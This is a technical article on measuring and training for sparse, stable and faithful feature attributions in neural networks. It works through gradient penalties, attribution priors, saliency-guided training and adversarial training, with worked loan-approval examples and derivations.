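# Training deep networks for sparse and stable explanations

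## Sparsity, stability and faithfulness, and how each is measured

A deep neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries on a loan form, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the network's weights, often millions of them, until the outputs match known examples. The trained weights do the task well but are almost useless for explaining why a particular applicant was refused a loan. The usual remedy is an *attribution*, a vector with one score per input feature for how much that feature contributed to the output.

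Suppose a bank uses a network with four input features and turns an applicant down. An attribution for that decision might consist of the scores −0.6 for existing debt, −0.2 for income, −0.1 for time in the current job and +0.1 for time at the current address. Debt counted most against the applicant. An attribution for an image classifier has one score per pixel, and people usually view the scores as a heat map, or saliency map.

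Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, also use the example of loan approval to explain what a good attribution needs. Customers, regulators and data scientists want the reason in simple terms, so weakly relevant features should get negligible scores (sparsity). The scores should also change little when the input barely changes (stability). Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, add that the highlighted features should be the ones the model actually relies on (faithfulness). The wider literature uses such terms inconsistently. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, surveyed the formulas and found the same property called robustness, stability and even fidelity, so it is worth checking what a paper computes before relying on the name it uses.

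### Gradients and what they measure

The simplest attribution is the *input gradient*. Write $f(x)$ for the network's score for its predicted class, on an input $x$ with $d$ features. Then the attribution is

$$\nabla_x f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right)$$

Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the score changes as one feature changes and the others stay fixed. Some training methods instead use the gradient of the loss (the training error), which is calculated the same way. In a linear model the gradient is the list of weights, which is identical for every applicant, but in a deep network it differs from input to input, so explanations based on it can be unstable.

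A rate is not a contribution, though. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, give a one-feature network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though the feature is responsible for the entire output. *Integrated gradients* (IG) deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $u$, an input that stands for "nothing here" such as a black image, and multiplying by the distance travelled in each feature:

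$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - u_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(u + \alpha(x-u)\big)\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives the feature its full credit of 1. In general, the IG scores add up to $f(x) - f(u)$, so they divide the whole change in output among the features. A drawback is that IG requires a choice of baseline, on which Nielsen and colleagues find no consensus. With a black baseline, black pixels always score zero, whatever role they play in the network.

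SHAP, another common method, estimates Shapley values from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added to those already included, over all possible orders of adding the features.

### Noisy maps, and two ways to deal with them

Natural training, or ordinary training on unperturbed examples, penalises wrong outputs but does not constrain the network's input gradients. Two networks that give the same outputs on every training example have the same loss, even if their input gradients at those examples are very different.

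Chalasani and colleagues analyzed how weights change during training in a one-layer network. Starting from zero, each weight moves on average in proportion to the association between its feature and the label, so even a weakly associated feature gains some weight. Many weak features can end up with sizeable weights, which directly affect the attribution in a one-layer network. With thousands of pixels, the attribution map looks speckled. Deep networks also have curvature, which is how fast the input gradient changes as the input changes. Subhash and colleagues cite work by Dombrowski and others suggesting that the surface of inputs with the same output is strongly curved, so the gradient can change a lot while the prediction stays the same.

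One response is to leave the network alone and repair the explanation. SmoothGrad, the best-known repair, adds random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that a SmoothGrad explanation cannot change faster than the network's largest gradient divided by $2\sigma$. This bound is loose for a steep network, and the only way to tighten it is to add more noise, which makes the map describe the inputs around the applicant more than the applicant. SmoothGrad may also take 50 to 200 passes through the network per explanation, by Nielsen and colleagues' estimate, while the plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass.

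The other response is to train the network differently, so that the plain gradient is already readable. Options include penalties on the gradient, smoother architectures and adversarial training (training on inputs perturbed, within a fixed limit, to raise the loss as much as possible). *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves that locally smooth prediction functions have locally robust explanations, for SHAP and several other explainers. However, training differently gives the bank a different network, whose accuracy and decision on the applicant may also differ, so a clean explanation of the new network does not explain the old one.

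### Sparsity

Most papers on training for sparse explanations use the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth. Take the absolute values of the scores and sort them from smallest to largest, $c_{(1)} \le \dots \le c_{(d)}$. Then

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{c_{(k)}}{\lVert c\rVert_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+\frac12}{d}$$

where $\lVert c\rVert_1$ is the sum of all the scores. For four features the multipliers on the right are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, with the largest going to the smallest score.

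- For (1, 1, 1, 1), every share is 0.25. The sum is 0.5, and $G = 0$.
- The loan example has sizes (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6). The sum is 0.0875 + 0.0625 + 0.075 + 0.075 = 0.3, so $G = 0.4$.
- For (0, 0, 0, 1), only the last term survives. The sum is 0.125 and $G = 0.75$.

That 0.75 is the ceiling for four features. In general the ceiling is $1 - 1/d$, which for an image is practically 1.

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tested fifteen measures against six requirements, and only the Gini index met all six. For instance, shifting weight from a large score to a small one should lower sparsity, and multiplying every score by ten should not change it. The Hoyer measure, $(\sqrt{d} - \lVert c\rVert_1/\lVert c\rVert_2)/(\sqrt{d}-1)$, with $\lVert c\rVert_2$ the square root of the sum of squares, also runs from 0 to 1 and gives the loan example 0.46. But it can change with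 the number of features even when the proportion of each score stays the same. Repeating the vector (0, 1) to get (0, 1, 0, 1) lowers the Hoyer measure from 1 to 0.59, while the Gini index stays at 0.5.

Counting the scores above a threshold is the easiest measure to explain to an applicant, but also the easiest to manipulate through the choice of threshold. The loan example has two causes at a threshold of 0.15 and four at 0.05.

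Adding features with a score of zero raises the Gini index. Hurley and Rickard count this as a virtue, but it means that a black border around a photograph can make an IG map "sparser" without changing what a person has to read. On naturally trained networks, Bhusal and colleagues measured average Gini values of 0.54 for the input gradient and 0.77 for IG on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), 0.49 and 0.61 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and 0.51 and 0.63 on ImageNette (ten classes of larger photographs). Some of IG's lead probably comes from the pictures rather than the network, especially on Fashion-MNIST, where the clothes appear against a black background.

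Scores drawn at random from a bell curve have a Gini index of about 0.41, so 0.5 is not far above the value for pure noise. This seems to match the judgment of the 65 graduate students in the same study, who gave the gradient maps of naturally trained networks an average of 2.08 out of 5 for sufficient information, with many calling the maps too noisy.

### Stability

*Input-side stability* is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. For images, a common way to measure it is to add random noise, keep only the noisy copies that the network still puts in the same class, and compare each copy's saliency map with the original's. The comparison uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which scores how well two images match in local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 when they are identical.

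Noise shows the typical case. For the worst case, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in the attribution $A$ to change in the input within a radius $r$:

$$L(x) = \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le r}\frac{\lVert A(x') - A(x)\rVert}{\lVert x' - x\rVert}$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used a limited number of trials to search for nearby inputs with very different explanations, so their estimates of instability are lower bounds. In one case, they perturbed a photograph of a bull mastiff. The copy looked the same and the network's probability for the breed only went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the saliency map was very different. Small continuous changes make little sense for categorical data, such as the entries on many loan forms, so for such data they took the maximum over real neighbours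 in the test set.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines *maximum sensitivity*, which drops the denominator and keeps the largest change, $\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\lVert A(x')-A(x)\rVert$. It is easier to estimate by random sampling. Both measures depend on the size of the scores, a weakness that matters a great deal when the training changes. Halving every gradient halves both measures, which counts as an improvement even though the map looks the same.

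*Output-side stability* starts from a different complaint. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should change where the model's behaviour changes, even between similar inputs, so the change in the explanation needs comparing with what happened in the model. Their *Relative Output Stability* (ROS) does this with the logits $z$, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities:

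$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'}\frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{A(x)-A(x')}{A(x)}\right\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert,\; c\big)}$$

The maximum is over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. The division in the numerator is feature by feature, and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower values are better, despite the name. If two feature scores of 0.5 become 0.6 and 0.4, each has changed by 20% and the numerator is 0.28. ROS is then 0.28 if the logits shift by 1, but 2.8 if they shift by only 0.1, because the same change in the explanation is divided by a smaller change in the output.

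Agarwal and colleagues compared seven methods, including a random control, on three datasets, one of which contained the records of 1,000 clients of a German bank. SmoothGrad outperformed the others by 12.7% on average, but no method was completely stable.

ROS is hard to compare across networks. Its numerator measures relative change, so an attribution score that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 adds more than a large score that changes by a fifth, and sparse attributions contain many tiny scores. A network whose outputs barely respond to perturbation also has a small denominator everywhere. Training that makes attributions sparser and outputs steadier can therefore worsen ROS simply because of how it is calculated.

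*Run stability* is the agreement between explanations of the same input from networks trained the same way with different random seeds or data samples. The usual measures are top-k overlap, the share of the $k$ highest-scored features that two attributions have in common, and rank correlation, which is 1 for the same ordering and −1 for the reverse. If one training run ranks the loan features debt, income, job, address, and a run with another seed ranks them debt, job, income, address, the applicant's top two reasons change from debt and income to debt and time in their job. Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings is still high, at 0.8, but the top-2 overlap is 0.5, which is the average for two random rankings of four features.

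"Stability" has at least one other meaning. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), an explanation is stable if adding a few more features to the selected ones leaves the prediction unchanged.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model relies on. It is the hardest of the three properties to measure, because nobody has the true explanation to compare with. All the tests measure it indirectly, by changing the input and checking whether the output responds as the attribution implies.

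Yeh and colleagues measure faithfulness with a formula called *infidelity*. For a random perturbation $I$, the attribution predicts that the output will change by $I^{\top}A(x)$, and the actual change is $f(x)-f(x-I)$. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two.

Removal tests are more common. *Deletion* removes features from the highest score down and tracks the output, which should fall fast if the scores are right. *Insertion* starts from a blank or blurred input and adds features in the same order, and the output should rise fast. Researchers reduce a deletion curve to a single number by averaging the drop over the steps. Bhusal and colleagues use a version of this called ROAD-AOPC, where higher is better.

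Removed pixels have to be replaced with something, and the replacement can affect the result. Black or grey patches create sharp edges that were absent from the training images, and those edges may themselves lower the output. ROAD fills the gaps with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels. ROAR instead retrains the network after each round of removal, which takes a lot of computation and tests a different network from the original. Nielsen and colleagues also report that when Tomsett and others checked removal scores on CIFAR-10, the scores varied widely between images, depended on how the gaps were filled, and ranked the attribution methods inconsistently. Although this check used only one dataset, it is a reason to be cautious about small differences on these tests. Comparisons between training methods need more caution, because a network that tolerates missing pixels will show a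 slow drop in output whatever the quality of its attributions.

A cruder check, which catches the worst failures, is to replace a trained network's weights with random numbers and see whether the maps change. Adebayo and others tried this on guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back to the input, and found that randomising the layers nearest the output made little difference. Its maps therefore cannot contain much information about what those layers learned.

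The three properties are logically independent. Suppose the bank sends every rejected applicant the same attribution, −1 for debt and 0 for everything else. This attribution is as sparse as four features allow and stays the same under any perturbation or retraining, but it is unfaithful because it doesn't depend on the network. Yeh and colleagues point out more generally that a constant explanation has the lowest possible sensitivity but is vacuous.

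## Penalties on input gradients and attributions

The most direct way to get a cleaner attribution is to include it in what training minimises. A gradient penalty adds a second term to the loss $\mathcal{L}$, so that training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L} \rVert$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes a large input gradient relative to a wrong answer. When $\lambda$ is zero, this is natural training. When $\lambda$ is very high, the network with the lowest total loss gives every applicant the same output. Its input gradient is zero everywhere, but the bank can't use it to distinguish between applicants.

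### One training step

Suppose the bank trains its network on one past applicant. The forward pass computes the output and the loss. A backward pass then takes the derivative of the loss back through the layers to the four input features, which gives $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$. The norm of this gradient, multiplied by $\lambda$, is added to the loss. Updating the weights requires the derivative of this total with respect to every weight. Because the penalty already contains a derivative, this means differentiating a second time. In effect, the forward and backward passes together form one network of twice the depth, and backpropagation runs through all of it.

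*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) measures computation by counting how many times a layer's weights are applied, since this takes up most of the computing time. For a network with $n$ layers, each training step needs $2n-1$ applications without a penalty and $4n-1$ with a penalty on the input gradient of the loss, or 19 and 39 for ten layers. If the penalty uses the gradient of something other than the loss, the count generally rises to $5n-2$, because the loss and penalty calculations share less work. Penalising the gradient of every class output separately takes 300 applications for the penalty alone with ten layers and ten classes, which Etmann's reordering of the calculation reduces to 219 for some common types of network.

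In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) found that each batch took slightly more than twice as long to train on. Memory use also rises because the second differentiation needs the intermediate values of both passes.

### Why the norm matters

The input gradients (3, 4, 0, 0) and (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) both have an ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of 5, so an ℓ2 penalty is the same for an explanation that uses two inputs as for one that uses four. Their ℓ1 norms (the sums of the absolute values) are 7 and 10, so an ℓ1 penalty is lower for the sparse explanation.

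The two penalties also affect individual scores differently. The derivative of a squared score is proportional to the score, so a squared ℓ2 penalty pushes a score of 0.01 a hundred times less than a score of 1 and hardly reduces the speckle. An ℓ1 penalty pushes both equally hard, so the smaller score reaches zero first.

An ℓ1 penalty favors a sparse gradient over a spread-out one only if the two are of similar size. The gradient (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) is as spread out as possible, yet its ℓ1 norm is 6, lower than the 7 of (3, 4, 0, 0). *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) raises this objection and proposes rewarding a high Gini index instead. That index is 0.54 for (3, 4, 0, 0) and 0 for any vector with equal nonzero entries, however small they are.

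### From double backpropagation to the Neural LASSO

In 1992, Drucker and LeCun introduced *double backpropagation*, which penalizes the squared ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input. They wanted to improve generalization, not explanations. In 2017, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez used a version of this penalty to correct explanations. They applied it only to features marked as irrelevant, but few datasets include such annotations.

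Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *The Neural LASSO*, put an ℓ1 penalty on the whole input gradient, which removed the need for annotations of irrelevant features. The method is named after the lasso, a linear regression whose ℓ1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. To measure sparsity, they counted a feature as effective if its gradient was at least a tenth of the largest one for the same example. The table reports AUC for the first four datasets (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and accuracy for the two image sets.

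| Dataset | Effective features, natural → penalised | Performance, natural → penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 8 → 2 | 0.943 → 0.994 |
| Adult income | 35 → 9 | 0.905 → 0.910 |
| Deaths from sepsis | 35 → 20 | 0.708 → 0.827 |
| Newsgroup articles | 4,167 → 35 | 0.900 → 0.820 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 408 → 166 | 99.3% → 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,472 → 1,432 | 80.9% → 79.3% |

The synthetic data are the best test because the features that decide each label are known. Each input belongs to one of six regions, and the region determines which two features matter. The penalised network had two effective features on average. This count is relative to the largest gradient, so a network can't lower it by shrinking all its gradients by the same factor, which means the penalty did concentrate them.

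The results in the other rows are mixed. On CIFAR-10 the network lost 1.6 points of accuracy and still had 97% of its effective features. On the newsgroup articles the explanations became over a hundred times shorter, but the network did worse than an ordinary logistic regression, at 0.891. The improvement on sepsis looks better than it is, because the natural network had overfitted and a linear model already scored 0.809. An ℓ1 penalty on the weights also made the gradients sparser, but less so, leaving 15 effective features on adult income and 27 on sepsis.

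Ross and Doshi-Velez went back to the squared ℓ2 norm, mainly as a defence against adversarial examples (inputs with small changes designed to cause errors). They also argued against repairs such as SmoothGrad. If a network is sensitive to background pixels, averaging those gradients away hides the sensitivity, so it is better to remove it through training.

Ross and Doshi-Velez offer limited evidence on explanations. The gradient maps of their penalised networks look smoother, but they say they can make no quantitative claims about them. They also showed 11 people digits altered to fool the networks. People read the altered digit as the one the attack intended in 16.4% of cases when the attack was on a penalised network, and in 2.0% when it was on a normally trained one. So people seem to recognise the changes that fool a penalised network more often than those that fool a normally trained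 one. With 11 people, this result is only suggestive, and it does not address sparsity, which an ℓ2 penalty does not favour.

### Penalising a better attribution

A gradient penalty misses a feature wherever the function is locally flat with respect to it, even if the output depends heavily on that feature. Integrated gradients would detect the feature, but they require 20 to 300 gradient calculations per example at every training step.

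Erion and colleagues got around this with *expected gradients*, which average IG over many baselines $u$ drawn from the training data:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\alpha}\left[(x_i-u_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(u+\alpha(x-u)\big)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Because this is an average, a training step can estimate it from a single random baseline and a single random point on the path. Each estimate is very noisy, but the noise averages out over thousands of steps. The cost is one extra gradient calculation per step, and nobody has to choose a baseline. Using more baselines per step gets expensive. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports that training with 32 of them took about 130 times the computing time and 3.5 times the memory of a cheaper attribution called X-Gradient.

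Erion and colleagues call any penalty on an attribution an *attribution prior*. For sparsity, they average the size of each feature's attribution over all examples and reward a high Gini index of those averages. They tested this by predicting who would be alive ten years later from the medical records of 13,000 people, with 118 features each. They trained the networks on only 100 people and repeated the experiment 200 times with different random samples.

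The Gini penalty on expected gradients gave more accurate and sparser networks than penalties on the weights. Replacing the Gini penalty with an ℓ1 penalty, or expected gradients with plain gradients, made the networks significantly less accurate and less sparse. An ℓ1 penalty on plain gradients, the closest match to the Neural LASSO, also did poorly on both measures.

Erion and colleagues measured sparsity with the same Gini index that their penalty maximises, which makes the sparsity result less impressive. The accuracy result doesn't have this problem, but it comes from a setting with more features than training examples, where almost any sensible restriction on the model helps.

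### Saliency-guided training

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, influence the gradient indirectly. At each step, their method ranks the input features by gradient and replaces the lowest $k$ with random values (in text, with a neighbouring word of higher rank). It then penalizes any difference between the network's outputs on the original and altered inputs, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two output distributions. This trains the network to ignore the features it already relied on least.

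The method uses the gradient only to choose which features to replace, so it doesn't need a second differentiation. It is still slow. On CIFAR-10, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 75 seconds instead of 24, and full training took about 155 minutes instead of 47. The method also needs twice the memory, to hold the altered batch.

On MNIST, removing the highest-scored pixels reduced accuracy faster after saliency-guided training, for all the attribution methods tested. On movie reviews, removing the words with the largest gradients lowered the predicted probability by 0.240 on average, compared with 0.200 after natural training. Keeping only those words lowered it by 0.013, compared with 0.042. But on two other text datasets, keeping randomly chosen words lowered the probability less than keeping the words chosen by any of the attribution methods, under either kind of training,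 so the small improvements on those datasets don't mean much.

The most useful results are on synthetic time series, where the informative features are known in advance. For a convolutional network, saliency guidance raised the precision of integrated gradients from 0.233 to 0.291 above chance. For a Transformer, that precision fell from 0.061 to 0.044, and five of the six attribution methods became less precise. Ismail and colleagues claim improvements across architectures, but these results don't support that claim for Transformers. A successor, *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (2022), combines saliency guidance with adversarial training for medical images.

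### Shrinking without concentrating

Halving every gradient lowers an ℓ1 or ℓ2 penalty, as it does the measures of input-side stability, but leaves the explanations just as cluttered. A classifier can do this without changing any decision by halving all its raw class scores. Another prior from Erion and colleagues makes maps smoother by penalising differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. They first divide each map by its standard deviation, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by scaling all attributions towards zero. The Gini index needs no such correction because scaling all attributions equally does not change it. Shrinking all attributions also lowers penalties on how much an attribution changes, rather than on its size.

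### Few features per applicant, or few features overall

A network might give four applicants the attributions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Each applicant's explanation uses a single feature, so it has the highest Gini index possible with four features. Averaged over the applicants, though, every feature counts equally and the index is 0. The Neural LASSO would permit this network, while the Gini penalty of Erion and colleagues would discourage it. Ross and colleagues consider this an advantage of the Neural LASSO, because the network can still use any feature where it matters.

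*LassoNet* (Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues, 2019) instead selects one set of features for all inputs. It gives each feature a direct linear connection to the output and allows the feature into the hidden layers only if the weight on that connection is not zero. An ℓ1 penalty acts on these direct weights. After each ordinary training step, a proximal step moves them towards zero and sets the smallest to exactly zero, which removes those features from the network. The output's gradient with respect to those features is then zero for every input, which none of the penalties above can guarantee. *A neural network with feature sparsity*, a thesis on the method, reports that LassoNet sometimes matches or improves on a standard network's test error while using far fewer features.

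Which kind is better depends on the purpose. A rejected applicant wants a short list of reasons and doesn't care if the next applicant's list is different. A hospital that wants to order fewer blood tests needs a model that uses the same few features for all its patients.

### The choice of output and of λ

An input-gradient penalty depends on which function is differentiated. In a one-layer, two-class network with weights $w$ that gives the correct class probability $p$, the gradient of the raw score is $w$ and the gradient of the loss is $(p-1)w$. The Neural LASSO penalises the gradient of the cross-entropy between the prediction and a uniform guess, which is $(p-\tfrac12)w$. At $p = 0.99$, the three gradients are $w$, $-0.01w$ and $0.49w$.

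A penalty on the loss gradient almost disappears for examples that the network classifies correctly and confidently, and training can reduce it by making the network more confident. The Neural LASSO penalty is lowest at $p = 0.5$, so it favours uncertain predictions, and Ross and colleagues noticed that their penalised networks were less certain. Neither effect is related to how many features the explanation contains. The gradient also may not reflect what the prediction depends on.

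The useful range of $\lambda$ can be narrow. With the smoothness prior on CIFAR-10, Erion and colleagues got 92.5% accuracy at $\lambda = 0.0001$ and 85% at 0.001, compared with 93% without a penalty. At 0.01, the next value they tried, the network did no better than chance.

Even with a well-chosen $\lambda$, the penalty controls the gradient only at and very near the training examples. *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) gives this as the reason gradient penalties alone do not stop adversarial examples. It also notes that adversarial training, which moves the inputs a finite distance, amounts to an ℓ1 gradient penalty when the moves are small.

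## Adversarial training as a source of sparse attributions

In adversarial training, the network learns from inputs perturbed to make the loss as large as possible, with no term added to the loss as in gradient penalties. Researchers developed the method as a defence against adversarial examples, and the sparser attributions were a side effect.

### The training algorithm

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the objective as

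$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label and $\delta$ for the perturbation. The norm $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single feature, so a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lets every feature move by up to 0.1 at the same time. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked inputs.

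For a deep network, no formula gives the worst perturbation, so training has to search for it. The cheapest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It computes the input gradient once and moves every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues recommend, searches more carefully:

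1. Start at a random point in the box of allowed inputs around $x$.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at that point.
3. Move every feature a small step in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Pull any feature that has left the box back to the edge.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then update the weights as if the final point were the training example.

The last step treats the worst perturbation as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses by showing that a gradient step computed at the true worst perturbation also lowers the worst-case loss. PGD is not guaranteed to find this perturbation, but when Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses were tightly clustered with no outliers. This suggests that if a much worse perturbation exists, gradients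 rarely lead to it.

The search takes a lot of computation. For MNIST, Chalasani and colleagues used 40 PGD steps per update and 100,000 updates, compared with 25,000 updates for natural training, which comes to about 160 times as many forward and backward passes. Random noise would take much less computation, but it is not an effective substitute because random changes to many features mostly cancel out. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits with random changes to every pixel, the networks still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for networks trained with neither noise nor adversarial examples and 17.9% for adversarially trained networks.

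### Where the ℓ1 norm comes from

The link to sparsity is easiest to see in a one-layer network. Suppose the bank labels past applicants $y = 1$ if they repaid and $y = -1$ if they defaulted, and gives each feature $x_i$ a weight $w_i$. The score is $\langle w,x\rangle = \sum_i w_i x_i$. The loss is $g(-y\langle w,x\rangle)$, where $g$ is nondecreasing, so moving the score towards the correct label never raises the loss. For logistic regression, $g(z) = \ln(1+e^z)$.

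A perturbation $\delta$ changes the quantity inside $g$ to

$$-y\langle w,x+\delta\rangle = -y\langle w,x\rangle - \sum_i y\,w_i\delta_i$$

The worst perturbation makes each term of the sum as harmful as possible. With $|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$, the most that feature $i$ can add is $\varepsilon|w_i|$, at $\delta_i = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$. Adding up the features gives

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y) = g\big(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 - y\langle w,x\rangle\big)$$

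So the ℓ1 norm of the weights, the same quantity that the lasso penalises, appears in the loss without anyone having added a penalty.

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this formula for logistic regression and pointed out how it differs from the lasso. The norm is inside $g$, so its effect depends on the slope of $g$. With logistic loss, the slope is 0.5 when the argument of $g$ is 0, and 0.007 when it is −5. Examples that the network classifies correctly by a wide margin therefore do very little to shrink the weights, whereas a lasso penalty shrinks them with the same strength throughout training.

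The difference between adversarial training and an ℓ1 weight penalty seems to matter in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues successfully trained deep networks on MNIST with adversarial examples at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer's weights left the network stuck at over 5% training error, even with a coefficient of only 0.0025. They also noticed that adversarial training made the weights more localised and easier to interpret.

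### Which weights shrink

An ℓ1 norm in the loss suggests sparse weights but doesn't show which weights will be small. Theorem 3.1 of Chalasani and colleagues does so for a single training step. It uses the *strength* of a feature, defined as $a_i = \mathbb{E}[y x_i]$ after shifting the feature so that zero is midway between its averages in the two classes. The strength is half the gap between those averages.

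Consider a feature that is independent of the others among applicants with the same label, and suppose that $g$ is convex, as it is for logistic and hinge loss. If the feature's weight is zero, one training step changes it on average by $\overline{g'}a_i$, where $\overline{g'}$ is the average slope of the loss and the learning rate is 1. If the weight is not zero, its average movement away from zero is at most

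$$\overline{g'}\,\big(a_i\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i) - \varepsilon\big)$$

and it approaches this bound as the weight gets small. A negative value means that the weight shrinks.

Suppose income has a strength of 0.5, time at the current address has a strength of 0.05, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average slope is 1, and both features have small positive weights. Under adversarial training, the weight on income grows by about 0.4 per step. The change in the weight on time at the address is bounded by 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so that weight shrinks. Under natural training, $\varepsilon$ is zero, and the two weights grow by about 0.5 and 0.05 per step.

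The class averages for time at the address are only 0.1 apart. Shifting each class by 0.1 towards the other reverses their order, so the feature's correlation with the class changes sign on the attacked inputs. For income, the same shift only narrows the gap between the averages from 1 to 0.8.

A weak feature's weight may not settle at exactly zero. At zero, perturbing that feature does no harm, so the next training step moves the weight away again and later steps push it back. A weight with the wrong sign shrinks under either kind of training, but faster under adversarial training. For a feature of strength 0.05, the bound is −0.15 with adversarial training and −0.05 without it.

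The theorem describes the average direction of one step, not the weights at the end of training, and the effect fades as the network improves and $\overline{g'}$ falls. The effect also depends on units. Measuring income in thousands rather than millions multiplies the feature's strength by 1,000 without changing $\varepsilon$, so the bank would have to put its features on a common scale first.

The assumption that features are independent is a bigger problem. Chalasani and colleagues allow for dependent features by grouping them, but the bound then applies to a weighted average over the group. Neighbouring pixels are so strongly related that the group might have to be the whole photograph, and the theorem would then no longer separate strong pixels from weak ones.

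### Stable explanations and adversarial training

In a one-layer network, sparse weights give sparse attributions. If the output is any smooth function $F$ of $\langle w,x\rangle$, integrated gradients reduce to

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \big(F(x)-F(u)\big)\,\frac{w_i(x_i-u_i)}{\langle w,x-u\rangle}$$

Each feature gets its share of the change in the score, and a feature with zero weight gets nothing.

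Chalasani and colleagues also use this formula to connect adversarial training with stability. Suppose the bank trains naturally but adds a penalty for unstable explanations. For each input $x'$ in the box around $x$, take the IG that explains the change in the loss from $x$ to $x'$. The penalty is the largest ℓ1 norm among these IGs. By their Theorem 5.1, the loss plus this penalty exactly equals the adversarial loss.

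The proof is short. Write $z = -y\langle w,x\rangle$ and let $t = -y\langle w,x'-x\rangle$ be the change in $z$. By the formula above, the ℓ1 norm of the IG is

$$\frac{|g(z+t)-g(z)|}{|t|}\;\sum_i |w_i(x'_i-x_i)|$$

The fraction is the slope of $g$ between $z$ and $z+t$. Because $g$ is convex, the slope is greatest at the largest $t$, which is $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$. The sum can't exceed $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ either. The worst perturbation from the previous derivation reaches both maxima at once, and the product is $g(z+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1) - g(z)$. Adding the ordinary loss, $g(z)$, gives the adversarial loss.

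Logistic loss with $w = (1, -0.5)$, $x = (1,1)$, $y = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ provides a numerical check. The score is 0.5 and the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-0.5}) = 0.474$. The worst perturbation moves the input to (0.9, 1.1), which lowers the score by $0.1 \times 1.5 = 0.15$ and raises the loss to $\ln(1+e^{-0.35}) = 0.533$. The increase of 0.059 equals the ℓ1 norm of the IG between the two inputs. The attributions are proportional to the magnitudes of the weights, so the first feature receives about 0.040 and the second about 0.020.

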